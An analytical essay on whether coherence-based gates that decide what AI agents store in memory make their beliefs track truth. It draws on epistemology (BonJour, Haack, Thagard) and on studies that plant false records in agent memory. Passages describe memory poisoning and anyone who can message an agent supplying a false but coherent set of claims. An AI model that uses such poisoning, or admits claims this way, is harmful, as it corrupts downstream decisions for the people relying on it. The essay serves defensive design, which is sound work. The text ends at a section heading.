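# Can coherence-based knowledge admission make an AI system's beliefs track truth?

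## What it means to admit a belief because it fits

Under coherence-based knowledge admission, an AI system stores a new claim if the claim fits well with those it already holds. The question of what to store comes up mostly with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps and sessions, usually with a large language model at their core. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while the agent works, so the agent has to keep anything it learns outside the model. It writes short claims to an external memory, called its belief store, and reads the relevant ones back when a later task needs them. A candidate claim is one being considered for storage, and an admission gate is the rule that determines whether it is stored.

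An agent that plans routes for delivery vans might store the claims that the river is in flood, that the ring road is open, and that vans from the north are arriving late. It then extracts a new claim from a message, "the north bridge is closed", and a gate decides whether to store it. If the gate admits the claim, the agent will plan around the bridge until something removes the claim. If the gate rejects it and the bridge really is closed, the agent may send a van there. A coherence-based gate would admit the claim, since floods close bridges and a closed bridge would explain the late vans. It is much less obvious than it looks that a policy of admitting claims on such grounds leaves the agent with truer beliefs.

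### Why an error at the moment of writing matters

A wrong claim in the store becomes a premise every time the agent retrieves it, while a wrong answer in a single conversation does its damage once. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, give this as the reason for checking claims before storing them. Better retrieval does not help, because even a perfect retrieval system will fetch the false claim along with the true ones.

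Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, measured the effect by planting errors in an agent's memory of a long conversation. They took questions the agent had answered correctly from that memory, changed the needed fact to a plausible wrong value, let the conversation run to its end and asked again. The agent now got 45% of the questions wrong, and in 97% of those wrong answers it quoted the altered record as its evidence. In a control run, where they only reordered the sentences of the same records, it got 2% wrong. Planting a wrong value raised the failure rate over the control by 68 percentage points when no other record carried the fact, but by 10 when another record or a stored image still supported the right answer.

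In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents write to a shared store and a separate model answer questions using only that store. When the store held one false claim relevant to a question and no true one, the model repeated the false claim in 97 to 99% of trials, in all four model families they tested. This is close to a worst case, because the model had no other source of information.

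A stored error can also lead to new ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, performs the current task worse because of it, and stores that performance as a new record. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting the original record does not by itself remove the records derived from it. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the north bridge is closed may store "the hospital run takes forty minutes", and that claim will remain after the belief about the bridge is corrected.

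The influence of a bad entry can still fade. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, followed planted errors through multi-turn conversations and found that their influence generally faded, but more slowly when the error had entered through memory than through the user's next question. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, compared with 27.5% for repairing the line of questioning.

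### Four tests a gate may apply

A gate has to check the candidate against something, and designers have used at least four different things.

A contradiction test checks whether the store contains anything that rules the candidate out. "The north bridge is closed" passes unless the store holds something like "vans are crossing the north bridge now". A store-support test requires the stored claims to make the candidate more probable, as "the river is in flood" does. A source test checks the claim against the document the agent drew it from. It could show, for example, that the driver's message reads "the north bridge was closed last week" and the model misread it. An agreement test looks for other sources that report the same thing, such as a second driver or the city's traffic feed.

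The contradiction test and the store-support test check whether a candidate fits existing beliefs, which may themselves be wrong. The source test and the agreement test use information from outside the store, though they can also fail. A source test will pass an accurate record of a false message, and an agreement test is reliable only to the extent that its sources are independent. Jiang and colleagues found the weakness of testing for fit in their own repair method, which checks answers against memory. When every record and every earlier version of it contain the same wrong value, all such checks pass. Without outside feedback, their model detected no error in two thirds of the cases with a planted wrong value.

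Actual systems mix the tests. Zhang and Li's gate uses a language model to rate how strongly the source text supports a claim, which makes it a source test despite its name. But in their trials on real conversations, the gate looks up supporting material in memory, so it also tests fit with the store. The gate of Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, admits a claim at once if feedback from the environment directly states it, and holds a generalisation back until later experience has supported it often enough. To count that support, it determines how each new claim relates to the stored ones, for instance whether it entails or contradicts them. *OntoAct* (2026) combines source links, structural consistency, empirical support and a tolerance for some contradiction, in proportions that vary with the type of knowledge. A good result for a mixed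 gate is therefore weak evidence about coherence, because the source check alone may have produced it.

### Consistency and coherence

The distinction between the contradiction test and the store-support test is an old one in philosophy. The contradiction test checks only for consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* gives the standard reason for thinking consistency too weak, which is that two claims can each be consistent with a set of beliefs and yet contradict each other. If the delivery agent's store holds nothing that bears on the north bridge, "the north bridge is closed" and "the north bridge is open" would each pass the contradiction test. The agent would admit whichever claim arrived first and then reject the other, so the order of arrival would determine which one it believed.

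Coherence is the degree to which claims support or agree with one another. Philosophers have found it hard to define, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* shows. In 1934, A. C. Ewing required each belief in a coherent set to follow logically from the rest taken together, a condition that hardly any everyday set of beliefs meets. C. I. Lewis loosened this in 1946, requiring only that each claim be more probable given all the others. The flood, the closed bridge and the late vans cohere in Lewis's sense, although no two of them entail the third. Laurence BonJour's 1985 account requires a coherent system to be consistent. The system becomes more coherent with more and stronger inferential links among its beliefs, and less coherent if it splits into unconnected parts or contains anomalies it cannot explain. BonJour gave little guidance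 on how to weigh these criteria against each other, so anyone building a gate has to decide whether a store with more links is more coherent overall than one with fewer anomalies.

### A test of truth or a definition of it

There is also a coherence theory of truth, on which a claim's truth consists in its cohering with a certain set of other claims. Different versions of the theory specify different sets. If the theory were right and the delivery agent's store were the specified set, any claim that fitted the store would be true by definition. Nobody proposes this for delivery agents. Whether the bridge is open doesn't depend on what the agent has stored.

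Coherentism is a theory of justification on which a belief is justified by its fit with other beliefs. Most of its modern defenders take truth itself to be something else, usually correspondence to the facts. The question about admission gates is also one of justification, namely whether fit is a good reason to take a claim as true.

Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that one cannot accept the theory of justification and stop there. Suppose truth were correspondence to the facts. A perfectly coherent set of beliefs might then fail to match the facts, so coherence could not be the test of truth. But coherence is the test, Blanshard held, and so truth cannot be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher's answer was that the argument works only if the test has to be infallible. A good but fallible test can come apart from the thing it tests for, as a medical test can from the disease. This seems right,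 and it sets a reasonable standard for a gate, which may make mistakes so long as it does better than chance. (The isolation objection, that fit among beliefs shows nothing about their relation to the world, denies that coherence alone can manage even that.)

### What tracking truth requires

A gate tracks truth if the claims it admits are true more often than the claims it rejects, and if the store as a whole moves toward the truth as evidence arrives. A gate can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it may sort an early batch of claims well and correctly admit "the north bridge is closed", but then reject every report that the bridge has reopened because those reports contradict the store.

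Usefulness is different from truth. Huang and Ma removed stored entries one at a time from the memories of four existing systems and found that roughly 12 to 33% of the entries made later performance worse. Some harmful entries were out of date. Others did not suit the later tasks, which can happen even when a claim is true, so the figure is not an estimate of how many stored claims are false.

Three rates describe how accurate a gate is. The false admission rate is the share of false candidates that the gate lets in. The true admission rate, or recall, is the share of true candidates that it lets in. The contamination rate is the share of false claims among those admitted. (Zhang and Li, who use this last measure, count a claim as false when it departs from its source text, which is not quite the same as being false about the world.)

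Suppose ten candidates reach the delivery agent in a day, six true and four false, and consider four gates.

| Gate | True claims admitted | False claims admitted | True admission rate | False admission rate | Contamination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits everything | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Admits half of each kind, at random | 3 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Very cautious | 1 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
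| Selective | 5 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 83% | 25% | 17% |

Judged on contamination alone, the very cautious gate is the best. Its store has no false claims, but it contains only one claim, so the agent plans its routes without the other five true ones. The random gate halves the number of false beliefs but leaves the store exactly as contaminated as it would be with no gate. A true admission rate above the false admission rate shows that a gate can tell true claims from false ones. Admitted claims are more often true than rejected ones exactly when this condition holds.

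Li and colleagues report both rates, and their results show why one is not enough. A policy that admits nothing has a false admission rate of zero, but the model that answered from the store declined to answer in all 1,551 trials in which the store had received no claims. Another rule required two supporting sources after merging near-duplicates. With agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, it kept out about 69% of the false candidates but also 87% of the true ones, so the false admission rate alone would make the rule look better than it was.

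### Prior, likelihood ratio and posterior

Bayes's theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* illustrates it with a diagnostic test: the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease depends on how the test behaves and also on how common the disease is. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the odds form, which *Bayes' rule*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, sets out, the three are related by a multiplication:

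$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the north bridge is closed one day in ten, so the prior odds of closure are 1 to 9. A driver reports that it is closed. Drivers send such a report on 80% of the days when the bridge is closed and, by mistake, on 10% of the days when it is open, so the likelihood ratio is 8. The posterior odds are 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. The report is fairly good evidence, but the bridge is still slightly more likely to be open than closed because closures are rare.

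Fit with the store affects this calculation through the prior. If the store holds "the river is in flood", and the bridge closes on 40% of flood days, the prior odds become 2 to 3. The same report now gives odds of 16 to 3, or about 84%, assuming that floods do not change how drivers report. This estimate is more accurate if the river is in flood. But if the flood claim is an old error, the added confidence is unjustified, and a gate that admits claims at 80% will store a second claim because of the first.

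One can treat admission itself as evidence in the same way. Its likelihood ratio is the true admission rate divided by the false admission rate. For the selective gate in the table, this is 83% over 25%, or about 3.3. Multiplying by the prior odds of 6 to 4 gives odds of 5 to 1, which matches the five true claims and one false claim in that gate's store. If the same gate instead receives nine false candidates for every true one, the odds that an admitted claim is true fall to about 0.37 to 1, and about 73% of the store is false, even though the gate's admission rates are unchanged. Contamination rates from different trials are comparable only if the same share of candidates was false, which is why Zhang and Li fixed that share at one half in all three of their benchmarks.

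## The isolation objection and the appeal to observation

The claim that the river was in flood made a closed bridge more probable, but the extra confidence was justified only if the flood claim was justified too. We can then ask what supports that claim, and what supports its support. This is the regress problem. A chain of reasons has to run on for ever, circle back to its start, or stop somewhere. Foundationalists hold that it stops at basic beliefs, which need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists deny that reasons form a chain. Laurence BonJour's *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) is one of the fullest defences of their view. Its central argument, which is also the best argument for a coherence-based gate, is that a system of beliefs that stays coherent while observations keep coming in is probably close to the truth.

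### Justifying a whole system

On BonJour's account, justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief gets it by belonging to the system. People rarely defend a belief that way. Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5* that everyday justification looks like a chain because it stops at the first premise the context allows. The delivery agent could defend "the north bridge is closed" by citing the flood and the late vans. If someone kept challenging the premises, the agent would eventually have to appeal to how well everything in its store fits together.

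Membership in a coherent system cannot be quite enough to justify a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a belief may belong to a very coherent system without contributing to its coherence. Adding "the mayor owns a parrot" to a store of a thousand well-connected claims about roads would hardly reduce the store's coherence. A gate built on BonJour's idea would therefore have to check what a candidate claim adds to that coherence.

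BonJour's criteria for coherence are consistency, inferential links, unity, freedom from anomalies, and having few beliefs that the others make improbable. Even consistency is hard to check. Hauptli quotes a calculation, which Alvin Goldman took from Christopher Cherniak, that a computer using a truth table to check 138 independent claims for consistency would need twenty billion years, even if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton. Practical software takes shortcuts and usually does far better, but a gate for a large store is likely to compare a candidate claim with only a few retrieved ones. BonJour's argument is about the coherence of the whole system, so it doesn't automatically apply to a candidate's fit with a sample of it.

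### Observation from the inside

BonJour accepted that a system of beliefs must take in something from outside to amount to knowledge of the world. But a coherentist cannot let observation justify a belief by itself, because that would make the belief basic. BonJour's solution, which builds on a suggestion by Wilfrid Sellars, is to separate the cause of a belief from its justification. An observational belief is "cognitively spontaneous", meaning that it occurs to a person without being inferred. Other beliefs in the system justify it, even though its cause lies outside the system.

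The example in Hauptli (2013), *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, is a person who looks at a desk and comes to believe that there is a red book on it. The person can reason as follows:

1. I have a spontaneous visual belief that there is a red book on the desk.
2. The conditions for seeing such things are good.
3. Spontaneous beliefs of this kind, in such conditions, are very likely to be true.
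4. So there is probably a red book on the desk.

The person's other beliefs, about the lighting and about how eyesight works, support the second and third premises. For the first, BonJour relied on the Doxastic Presumption, the assumption that people have a roughly correct grasp of what they believe.

BonJour's Observation Requirement is that any justified system must attribute reliability to some kinds of spontaneous belief. The delivery agent's store might meet this requirement by including the belief that readings from the bridge cameras are usually right in daylight. If the store implied that the north bridge was closed, a daylight reading that it was open would then conflict with the store. To ignore the reading, the agent would have to find a fault in the camera or give up the general claim about cameras, and either change might make the store less coherent elsewhere. So a coherentist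 system can in principle correct itself.

### The argument from the long run

*Lectures on Bonjour’s The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8* (Hauptli, 2013) quotes BonJour's conclusion that a system is likely to correspond closely to reality if it stays coherent and stable over the long run while continuing to meet the Observation Requirement. The likelihood grows with the system's coherence and with the length of the run. The argument has two premises. The first is that coherence that survives a constant flow of observations needs an explanation, because a series of conflicting observations could easily destroy it. The second is that the best explanation is that the world causes the observational beliefs to be mostly right and that the system as a whole roughly matches the world.

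Some invented numbers show how strong this can be. Suppose the agent's store makes a prediction about the bridges each morning and a camera reading either agrees with it or doesn't. If the store is roughly right, the reading agrees 95% of the time, and if the store is badly wrong, half the time. Suppose also that, once it is settled whether the store is right, agreement on one morning tells us nothing about agreement on another. Ten agreements in a row then have a likelihood ratio of

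$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.5}\right)^{10} \approx 613$$

With prior odds of 1 to 9 that the store is roughly right, the posterior odds are about 68 to 1, a probability of almost 99%.

But the calculation assumes that the cameras respond to the bridges. BonJour wanted to argue for the link between beliefs and the world, so he could not start from measured rates like these. He instead compared explanations before considering any empirical evidence. The rivals to the truth hypothesis included chance and a demon that feeds people false experiences. BonJour granted that a suitably designed demon hypothesis predicts a coherent system as well as the truth hypothesis does, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 at best. The comparison then depends on their priors. An unspecified demon could produce any pattern of beliefs, so a coherent pattern would be surprising. Specifying that the demon wants exactly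 this pattern removes the surprise but, BonJour argued, makes the hypothesis very improbable.

BonJour admitted that the truth hypothesis has the same weakness, since very few of the ways a world could cause beliefs would make them accurate. He replied that evolution can explain how creatures with accurate spontaneous beliefs came to exist. William Alston objected that one could just as easily add an explanation of the demon's preferences to the demon hypothesis, and that the evidence for evolution comes from the very beliefs under examination. His objection seems to me decisive against an argument that cannot use empirical evidence.

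The designer of a delivery agent has good empirical evidence that cameras exist, and need not worry about demons. The designer should worry about ordinary mechanisms that keep the store coherent whether or not it is true. BonJour considered explanations of this sort and thought them unlikely, because a distorted picture would have to match the real world in structure to survive so many observations. But an admission gate can keep the store coherent without any such match. If it discards every reading that disagrees with the store, all the admitted readings will agree with it, whether the store is right or wrong. Their likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and after ten of them the odds are still 1 to 9.

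### Two objections and two road maps

The isolation objection and the alternative systems objection are different arguments, though they often appear together. Suppose the agent could hold either of these two maps of the morning's traffic.

| Map A | Map B |
|---|---|
| The north bridge is closed | The south bridge is closed |
| Traffic has moved to the south bridge | Traffic has moved to the north bridge |
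| The road to the south bridge is jammed | The road to the north bridge is jammed |
| Vans using the south bridge arrive late | Vans using the north bridge arrive late |

Map B is Map A with "north" and "south" exchanged. Every explanation and every gap in one has a counterpart in the other. If the agent had no prior reason to expect trouble at one bridge more than the other, the probabilities match too, and the maps are equally coherent on any reasonable account.

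The isolation objection can be put like this:

1. Coherence depends only on how the beliefs in a system are related to one another.
2. If nothing outside the system has shaped the beliefs, they are as likely to be related in that way when they are false as when they are true.
3. A feature that is equally likely in both cases is no evidence of truth.
4. So the coherence of such a system is no evidence that its beliefs are true.

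Suppose a language model wrote Map A with no information about the day's traffic. The closure still explains the diversion, and the diversion still explains the jam. The map would be just as coherent on a morning when the south bridge was closed instead.

The alternative systems objection is about choosing:

1. For any coherent system, there is another that is equally coherent and contradicts it.
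2. If coherence is enough for justification, equally coherent systems are equally justified.
3. Two systems that contradict each other cannot both be wholly true.
4. So coherence cannot be enough to show which system to believe.

Here the agent has both maps, and coherence gives it no reason to prefer either. BonJour noted that negating every belief in a system is not enough to produce a rival, since the negations may be unrelated to one another. This is correct, but exchanging the names avoids the problem.

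Answering one objection may not answer the other. If only one coherent map were possible, the second objection would fail, but someone would still have to show that the city matches that map. Real sensors would give the agent contact with the city, but if they reported that one of the two bridges was closed and not which one, both maps would fit the reports. Both are objections to what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* calls strong coherentism, the view that a belief is justified if and only if it belongs to a coherent system. They don't settle whether coherence is necessary for justification, or whether it helps justify a belief.

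### Whether the Observation Requirement gets out of the system

BonJour's requirement does not break the tie between the maps, because both can meet it. Map A can include the claims that camera readings are usually right and that this morning's reading showed the north bridge closed. Map B can include the same claim about camera readings, along with the claim that this morning's reading showed the south bridge closed. The maps are then still equally coherent.

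BonJour answered in 1985 that a system counts only if someone actually holds it and goes on using it. An agent that relied on Map B would soon receive readings of a closed north bridge, and Map B would start to lose coherence. BonJour concluded that the supposed multitude of rival systems shrinks to the bare possibility of two or so, leaving "a very weak objection".

This is a good answer for an agent with working cameras because the readings really arrive. But a coherentist may appeal only to the belief that they arrive, and Map B can include a belief about a long history of matching readings. As Hauptli notes, BonJour himself wrote in 1985 that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world".

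Haack's *Reply to BonJour* (1997) poses a dilemma. If the system only has to believe that some of its beliefs come from experience, the requirement is coherentist but does not guarantee any input. If some of the beliefs must really come from experience, the requirement guarantees input, but justification is no longer purely a relation among beliefs.

BonJour later agreed. *Haack on Justification and Experience* (BonJour, 1997) concedes that no genuinely coherentist theory can set standards that guarantee input from the world. The alternative systems objection "recurs all over again", and the 1985 answer had relied on a direct awareness of one's own beliefs, which a coherentist is not entitled to assume. By 1999 BonJour was calling the view "pretty obviously untenable, indeed hopeless", as quoted in *Coherentism*. The 1997 paper still gives coherence a large place in the correct theory, however,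 and treats weak foundationalism as a serious candidate. On that view, some beliefs have a little credibility of their own, which coherence can increase.

In 1985 BonJour had explicitly denied that spontaneous beliefs have any such initial credibility. (BonJour's dispute with C. I. Lewis over witnesses was about whether agreement can produce justification where there was none to begin with.) So the Observation Requirement answers the objections only if we read it in a way that gives up pure coherentism.

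### Letting the world in openly

Nicholas Rescher's procedure starts from truth-candidates, claims that already have something in their favour. These may contradict one another, so the procedure finds the consistent sets of candidates to which no other candidate can be added without contradiction. It then accepts the most plausible of these sets.

Suppose the agent has three candidates: a camera reading that the north bridge is closed, a driver's report that it is open, and a log entry that a van crossed it a minute ago. The camera reading conflicts with each of the others, so the candidates divide into two consistent sets, the reading alone and the report with the log entry. The procedure has to choose between these sets by plausibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that plausibility has no obvious connection with coherence in the sense of mutual support.

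Nobody has put Map B forward, so it never becomes a candidate. This rules out invented rivals, but only to the extent that being a candidate is connected to being true. If a claim becomes a candidate merely by arriving in a message, anyone who can send the agent a message can supply all of Map B. Rescher's method works if candidates need some real credibility before the comparison starts, and it is then a form of weak foundationalism. Paul Thagard makes a similar concession in his computer models of coherence, which give reports of observation some acceptability of their own.

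Susan Haack compares the structure of evidence to a crossword. The clues correspond to experience, and the entries already filled in to a person's other beliefs. Someone who ignored the clues could fill the grid with words that cross perfectly, probably in many ways. Map A and Map B are two such grids, and a camera reading is a clue that fits only one. On her account, how far a person is justified in a belief depends on how well the evidence supports it, how secure the supporting beliefs are independently of that belief, and how much of the relevant evidence the person has. The evidence must include some experience. Her account meets both objections as well as any theory of fallible evidence can, but it abandons coherentism.

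Haack denies that the result is weak foundationalism and calls it foundherentism. The disagreement is about whether any belief has credibility independently of all the others. BonJour suggested that a weak foundationalist can let basic beliefs support one another, and doubted that the best theory falls clearly on either side. Haack answered that a person could hardly believe that there is a dog in the room without other beliefs about dogs or how to recognise them, so it makes little sense to work out the belief's credibility before considering those other beliefs. For a gate, the question is whether to give every camera reading a fixed starting weight or to let the weight depend on the stored beliefs about that camera. The second option seems better because cameras break, but it lets a false belief about a camera suppress its readings.

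### Only a belief can be a reason

Donald Davidson rejected the demand for outside justification, holding that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. According to the underlying argument, which BonJour attributes to both Davidson and Karl Popper, justification is a matter of logical relations. An experience isn't a claim, so it cannot entail or contradict one. Experience can therefore cause a belief but cannot justify it.

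Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't answer the isolation objection. It rules out one possible source of justification but leaves open whether the other, fit with other beliefs, has any connection with truth. To supply that connection, Davidson argued that belief is by its nature mostly true. What a person's beliefs are about depends partly on what normally causes them, so an interpreter who found someone mostly wrong would have misunderstood what they believed. Each belief then starts with a presumption in its favour, which coherence can strengthen. Because the presumption does not come from the coherence of the particular system, Davidson's position is close to a weak foundationalism in which every belief is slightly basic. *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* (Brons, 2016) suggests that Davidson's view may not be a coherence theory.

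The argument does not transfer well to a belief store. Davidson was writing about people, whose sense organs connect their beliefs with their surroundings. An engineer can load Map B into an agent that has no camera, and "the south bridge is closed" will still be about the south bridge, because the sentence gets its meaning from the people who use the language. All four claims may be false, and reinterpreting them will not make them true.

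Haack's reply to the argument about reasons is more useful to a designer. If two people believe the same thing, the one whose belief rests on stronger evidence is better justified. Justification therefore depends on what causes a belief as well as on its logical relations. Likewise, two agents may store identical claims, one from camera readings and the other from a language model's guesses. A gate that compares only the contents of the stores will treat the two stores the same way.

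### What could count as an observation for an agent

BonJour uses only the person's system of beliefs to test whether a belief is spontaneous. The system should contain no beliefs from which the person could plausibly have inferred that belief, and no belief that they did infer it. Very specific detail is a further sign of spontaneity, since people rarely infer the exact shade of what they see.

For a language model, this test is misleading. Suppose the model invents the claim that a blue recovery truck is towing a lorry off the north bridge's eastern ramp. The claim passes every part of the test because nothing in the store implies it, no stored claim describes it as an inference, and it is detailed. An agent therefore needs to know what caused a claim, which means keeping its source lineage, the record of where the claim came from and what it was derived from.

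An agent can lose this information even when its software appears to be recording it, as Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) describe in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. Agents get much of their information through tool calls, which are requests to outside programs whose results become part of the model's input. Many systems treat all these results as observations. Some tools read a sensor or a database, but others pass the question to a second language model. If the delivery agent asks a "road expert" tool of this kind about the north bridge, and the second model guesses that it is closed, such a system treats the guess like a camera reading.

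Romanchuk and Bondar define a claim's warrant as the observations behind it together with the rules of inference that lead from them to the claim. Semantic laundering occurs when a claim with weak warrant passes through an interface and the system gives the output strong warrant, although no new observation and no new validated rule has come in. They then offer a theorem with three assumptions:

1. The system treats claims from the agent and claims from its tools as interchangeable.
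2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It gives each claim a status, such as fit to assert or fit to refuse, and generated claims can influence that status.

The agent's model generates a claim and passes it to a tool that contains a second model. Under the second assumption, that model's reply becomes an observation. Under the third, the observation affects the status of the original claim, so one generated claim helps to certify another. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in such a system, and that a more capable second model would not remove it.

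Romanchuk and Bondar explain convincingly how a guess comes to be treated as an observation, but "circular" is too strong. One witness can confirm another even though both give only testimony. If the second model says the bridge is closed more often when it is closed than when it is open, that answer has a likelihood ratio above 1 and is evidence, though an observation may be much better evidence. It follows that the system has given the reply the wrong weight. The theorem also cannot serve as independent evidence against coherentism, because Romanchuk and Bondar assume that internal coherence is not a sufficient ground for knowledge. They report no experiments and hold that a result of this kind needs none.

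The proposed remedy is to sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the system must never count as observations. This would keep out the road expert's guess, but it would not catch every guess. A search of the agent's own belief store is a database query, so a gate that classified claims by type of tool would count an old guess retrieved from memory as an observation. To prevent this, the agent has to store each claim with its original label. Cameras raise a harder problem, because something must turn the image into the sentence "the north bridge is closed", and in many systems that will be a generative model, whose claims cannot count as observations. BonJour similarly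 objected that Haack gives no real account of how a wordless experience comes to support one particular claim. In an agent, one can at least measure how often the captions are right.

### Coherent explanations with real feedback

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, tested how language models explain systems they can observe only indirectly. The main model was Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.2 as a check. Both have since been superseded. In one task, the model tried to make ten small benchmark programs run faster. In each of ten rounds, it received a few hardware measurements, such as how often the processor failed to find data in its fast cache memory. It then stated a hypothesis about what was slowing the program, chose one of twelve code changes, and received the result. The changes improved performance 72% of the time, but the hypotheses matched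 the measured changes only 41% of the time.

In a second task, the model adjusted the training of a small image-recognition network. It had fairly direct access to the relevant quantities, including the network's error and how sharply its parameters were changing. Its hypotheses matched the measurements 90% of the time, but its interventions helped only 60% of the time. Chacón Sartori describes the explanations as equally coherent in both tasks and concludes that coherence does not indicate whether an explanation matches the facts.

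The figures are weaker evidence than they look. Chacón Sartori assumed that coherence was constant, because the model had to set out its reasoning in a fixed format, and did not measure it. The study therefore cannot show whether more coherent explanations were more often right. The matching score is also a proxy, since a measurement can move in the predicted direction by coincidence, or a correct hypothesis can leave no trace in the available measurements. Chacón Sartori puts the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. The two tasks differed in more than what the model could see, including the number of possible changes and how much established advice about them the model had probably met in training. Varying the quality of the measurements within one task would have been a better test.

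It also matters what the explanations were coherent with. In one benchmark, the model proposed to speed up a program by reducing cache misses. The program ran slightly faster, by 1.3% at best, but the miss rate stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%. The explanation was internally consistent but conflicted with this feedback. By BonJour's criteria, the unchanged miss rate is an anomaly, so a system that kept both the explanation and the reading would have been less coherent. A gate that checked only the model's reasoning would have admitted "the change worked by reducing cache misses", but one that also compared the claim with the stored readings could have rejected it.

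## Programs that accept the most coherent set of claims

A new claim will often fit some stored readings and clash with others, so a gate that compares them needs a rule for weighing fits against clashes. Paul Thagard worked out such a rule in the 1980s and 1990s. A program takes a set of claims and the links between them and computes which claims to accept. People used to write the claims and draw the links by hand. Language models can now do both, and researchers have also used coherence to choose among a model's own answers. In all of this work, coherence rules out many combinations of beliefs. But the right combination is as coherent as the one that swaps its accepted and rejected claims, so choosing between them requires something besides coherence.

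### Coherence as a constraint problem

Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt gave the computation its general form in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (1998):

1. List the claims under consideration.
2. Draw a positive link between any two claims that fit together and a negative link between any two that conflict. Give each link a weight for its strength.
3. Split the claims into an accepted group and a rejected group.
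4. Count a positive link as satisfied if both of its claims are in the same group, and a negative link as satisfied if they are in different groups.
5. Add up the weights of the satisfied links. The most coherent split is the one with the highest total.

For claims that explain one another, Thagard gave seven principles:

1. *Symmetry.* If one claim coheres with another, the other coheres with it to the same degree.
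2. *Explanation.* A hypothesis coheres with what it explains and with any other hypothesis that helps to explain it. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are.
3. *Analogy.* Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere.
4. *Data priority.* A claim that describes an observation has some acceptability of its own.
5. *Contradiction.* Claims that contradict each other conflict.
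6. *Competition.* Two hypotheses that explain the same fact conflict, unless there is an explanatory connection between them.
7. *Acceptance.* The acceptability of a claim depends on its coherence with the other claims.

Suppose an agent that looks after an office's computers observes that the server went down (E1) and the lights stayed on (E2). It considers two hypotheses, that the power failed (H1) and that the software crashed (H2). Either hypothesis would explain E1, so H1–E1 and H2–E1 are positive links. The hypotheses compete, so H1–H2 is a negative link. H1–E2 is also negative, because the lights go out when the power fails. Each link has a weight of 1.

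| Accepted | Rejected | H1–E1 (positive) | H2–E1 (positive) | H1–H2 (negative) | H1–E2 (negative) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, E2, H2 | H1 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| E1, E2, H1 | H2 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| E1, E2, H1, H2 | none | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| E1, E2 | H1, H2 | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| H1 | E1, E2, H2 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

If the agent accepts both observations, its best choice is to accept that the software crashed and reject that the power failed. This conclusion is sensible. A power failure would explain the dead server equally well, but it conflicts with the lights being on.

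### Why the observations have to come first

The bottom row of the table is the top row with "accepted" and "rejected" swapped. It accepts that the power failed and rejects everything else, including both of the agent's observations, and it satisfies the same links as the top row.

This happens with every set of claims. Let $s_i$ be $+1$ if claim $i$ is accepted and $-1$ if it is rejected, and let $\sigma_{ij}$ be $+1$ for a positive link and $-1$ for a negative one. The score is

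$$W=\sum_{\text{links } ij} w_{ij}\,\frac{1+\sigma_{ij}\,s_i s_j}{2}$$

Exchanging the groups changes the sign of every $s_i$ but leaves each product $s_i s_j$ unchanged. The links record only which claims belong together, so they cannot determine which group is true. This is an exact version of the alternative systems objection, in which the rival system is the set of claims that the best system rejects.

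Data priority breaks the tie. Thagard's programs implement it as a positive link from each observation to a special element that is always accepted. If those links have weight $d$, the top row scores $3+2d$ and the bottom row still scores 3, so any positive $d$ puts the top row ahead.

The same links prevent a less obvious mistake. Without them, the agent could also score 3 by accepting E1 and H1 and rejecting E2 and H2, which would mean believing that the power failed and dismissing the observation about the lights. With the links, this combination scores $3+d$, which is less than $3+2d$. If $d$ is small, however, enough other evidence for a power failure can still outweigh the observation about the lights.

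A designer also has to check that every group of linked claims includes an observation. If two groups have no links between them, the program can swap "accepted" and "rejected" in just one of them and get an equally good split. In general, $k$ unconnected groups have at least $2^k$ equally good splits, and an observation in one group doesn't help the program choose which claims to accept in the others.

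The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that BonJour's criterion of more and stronger inferential links tends to favour large systems, because more beliefs allow more connections. Thagard's total has a similar tendency. Adding a claim can never lower the best attainable score, because the old links can stay as they were and the new ones can only add to the total. A gate that admitted any claim that did not reduce the score would therefore admit everything. The gate must instead check which group the claim falls into in the best split.

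### Language models that draw the links

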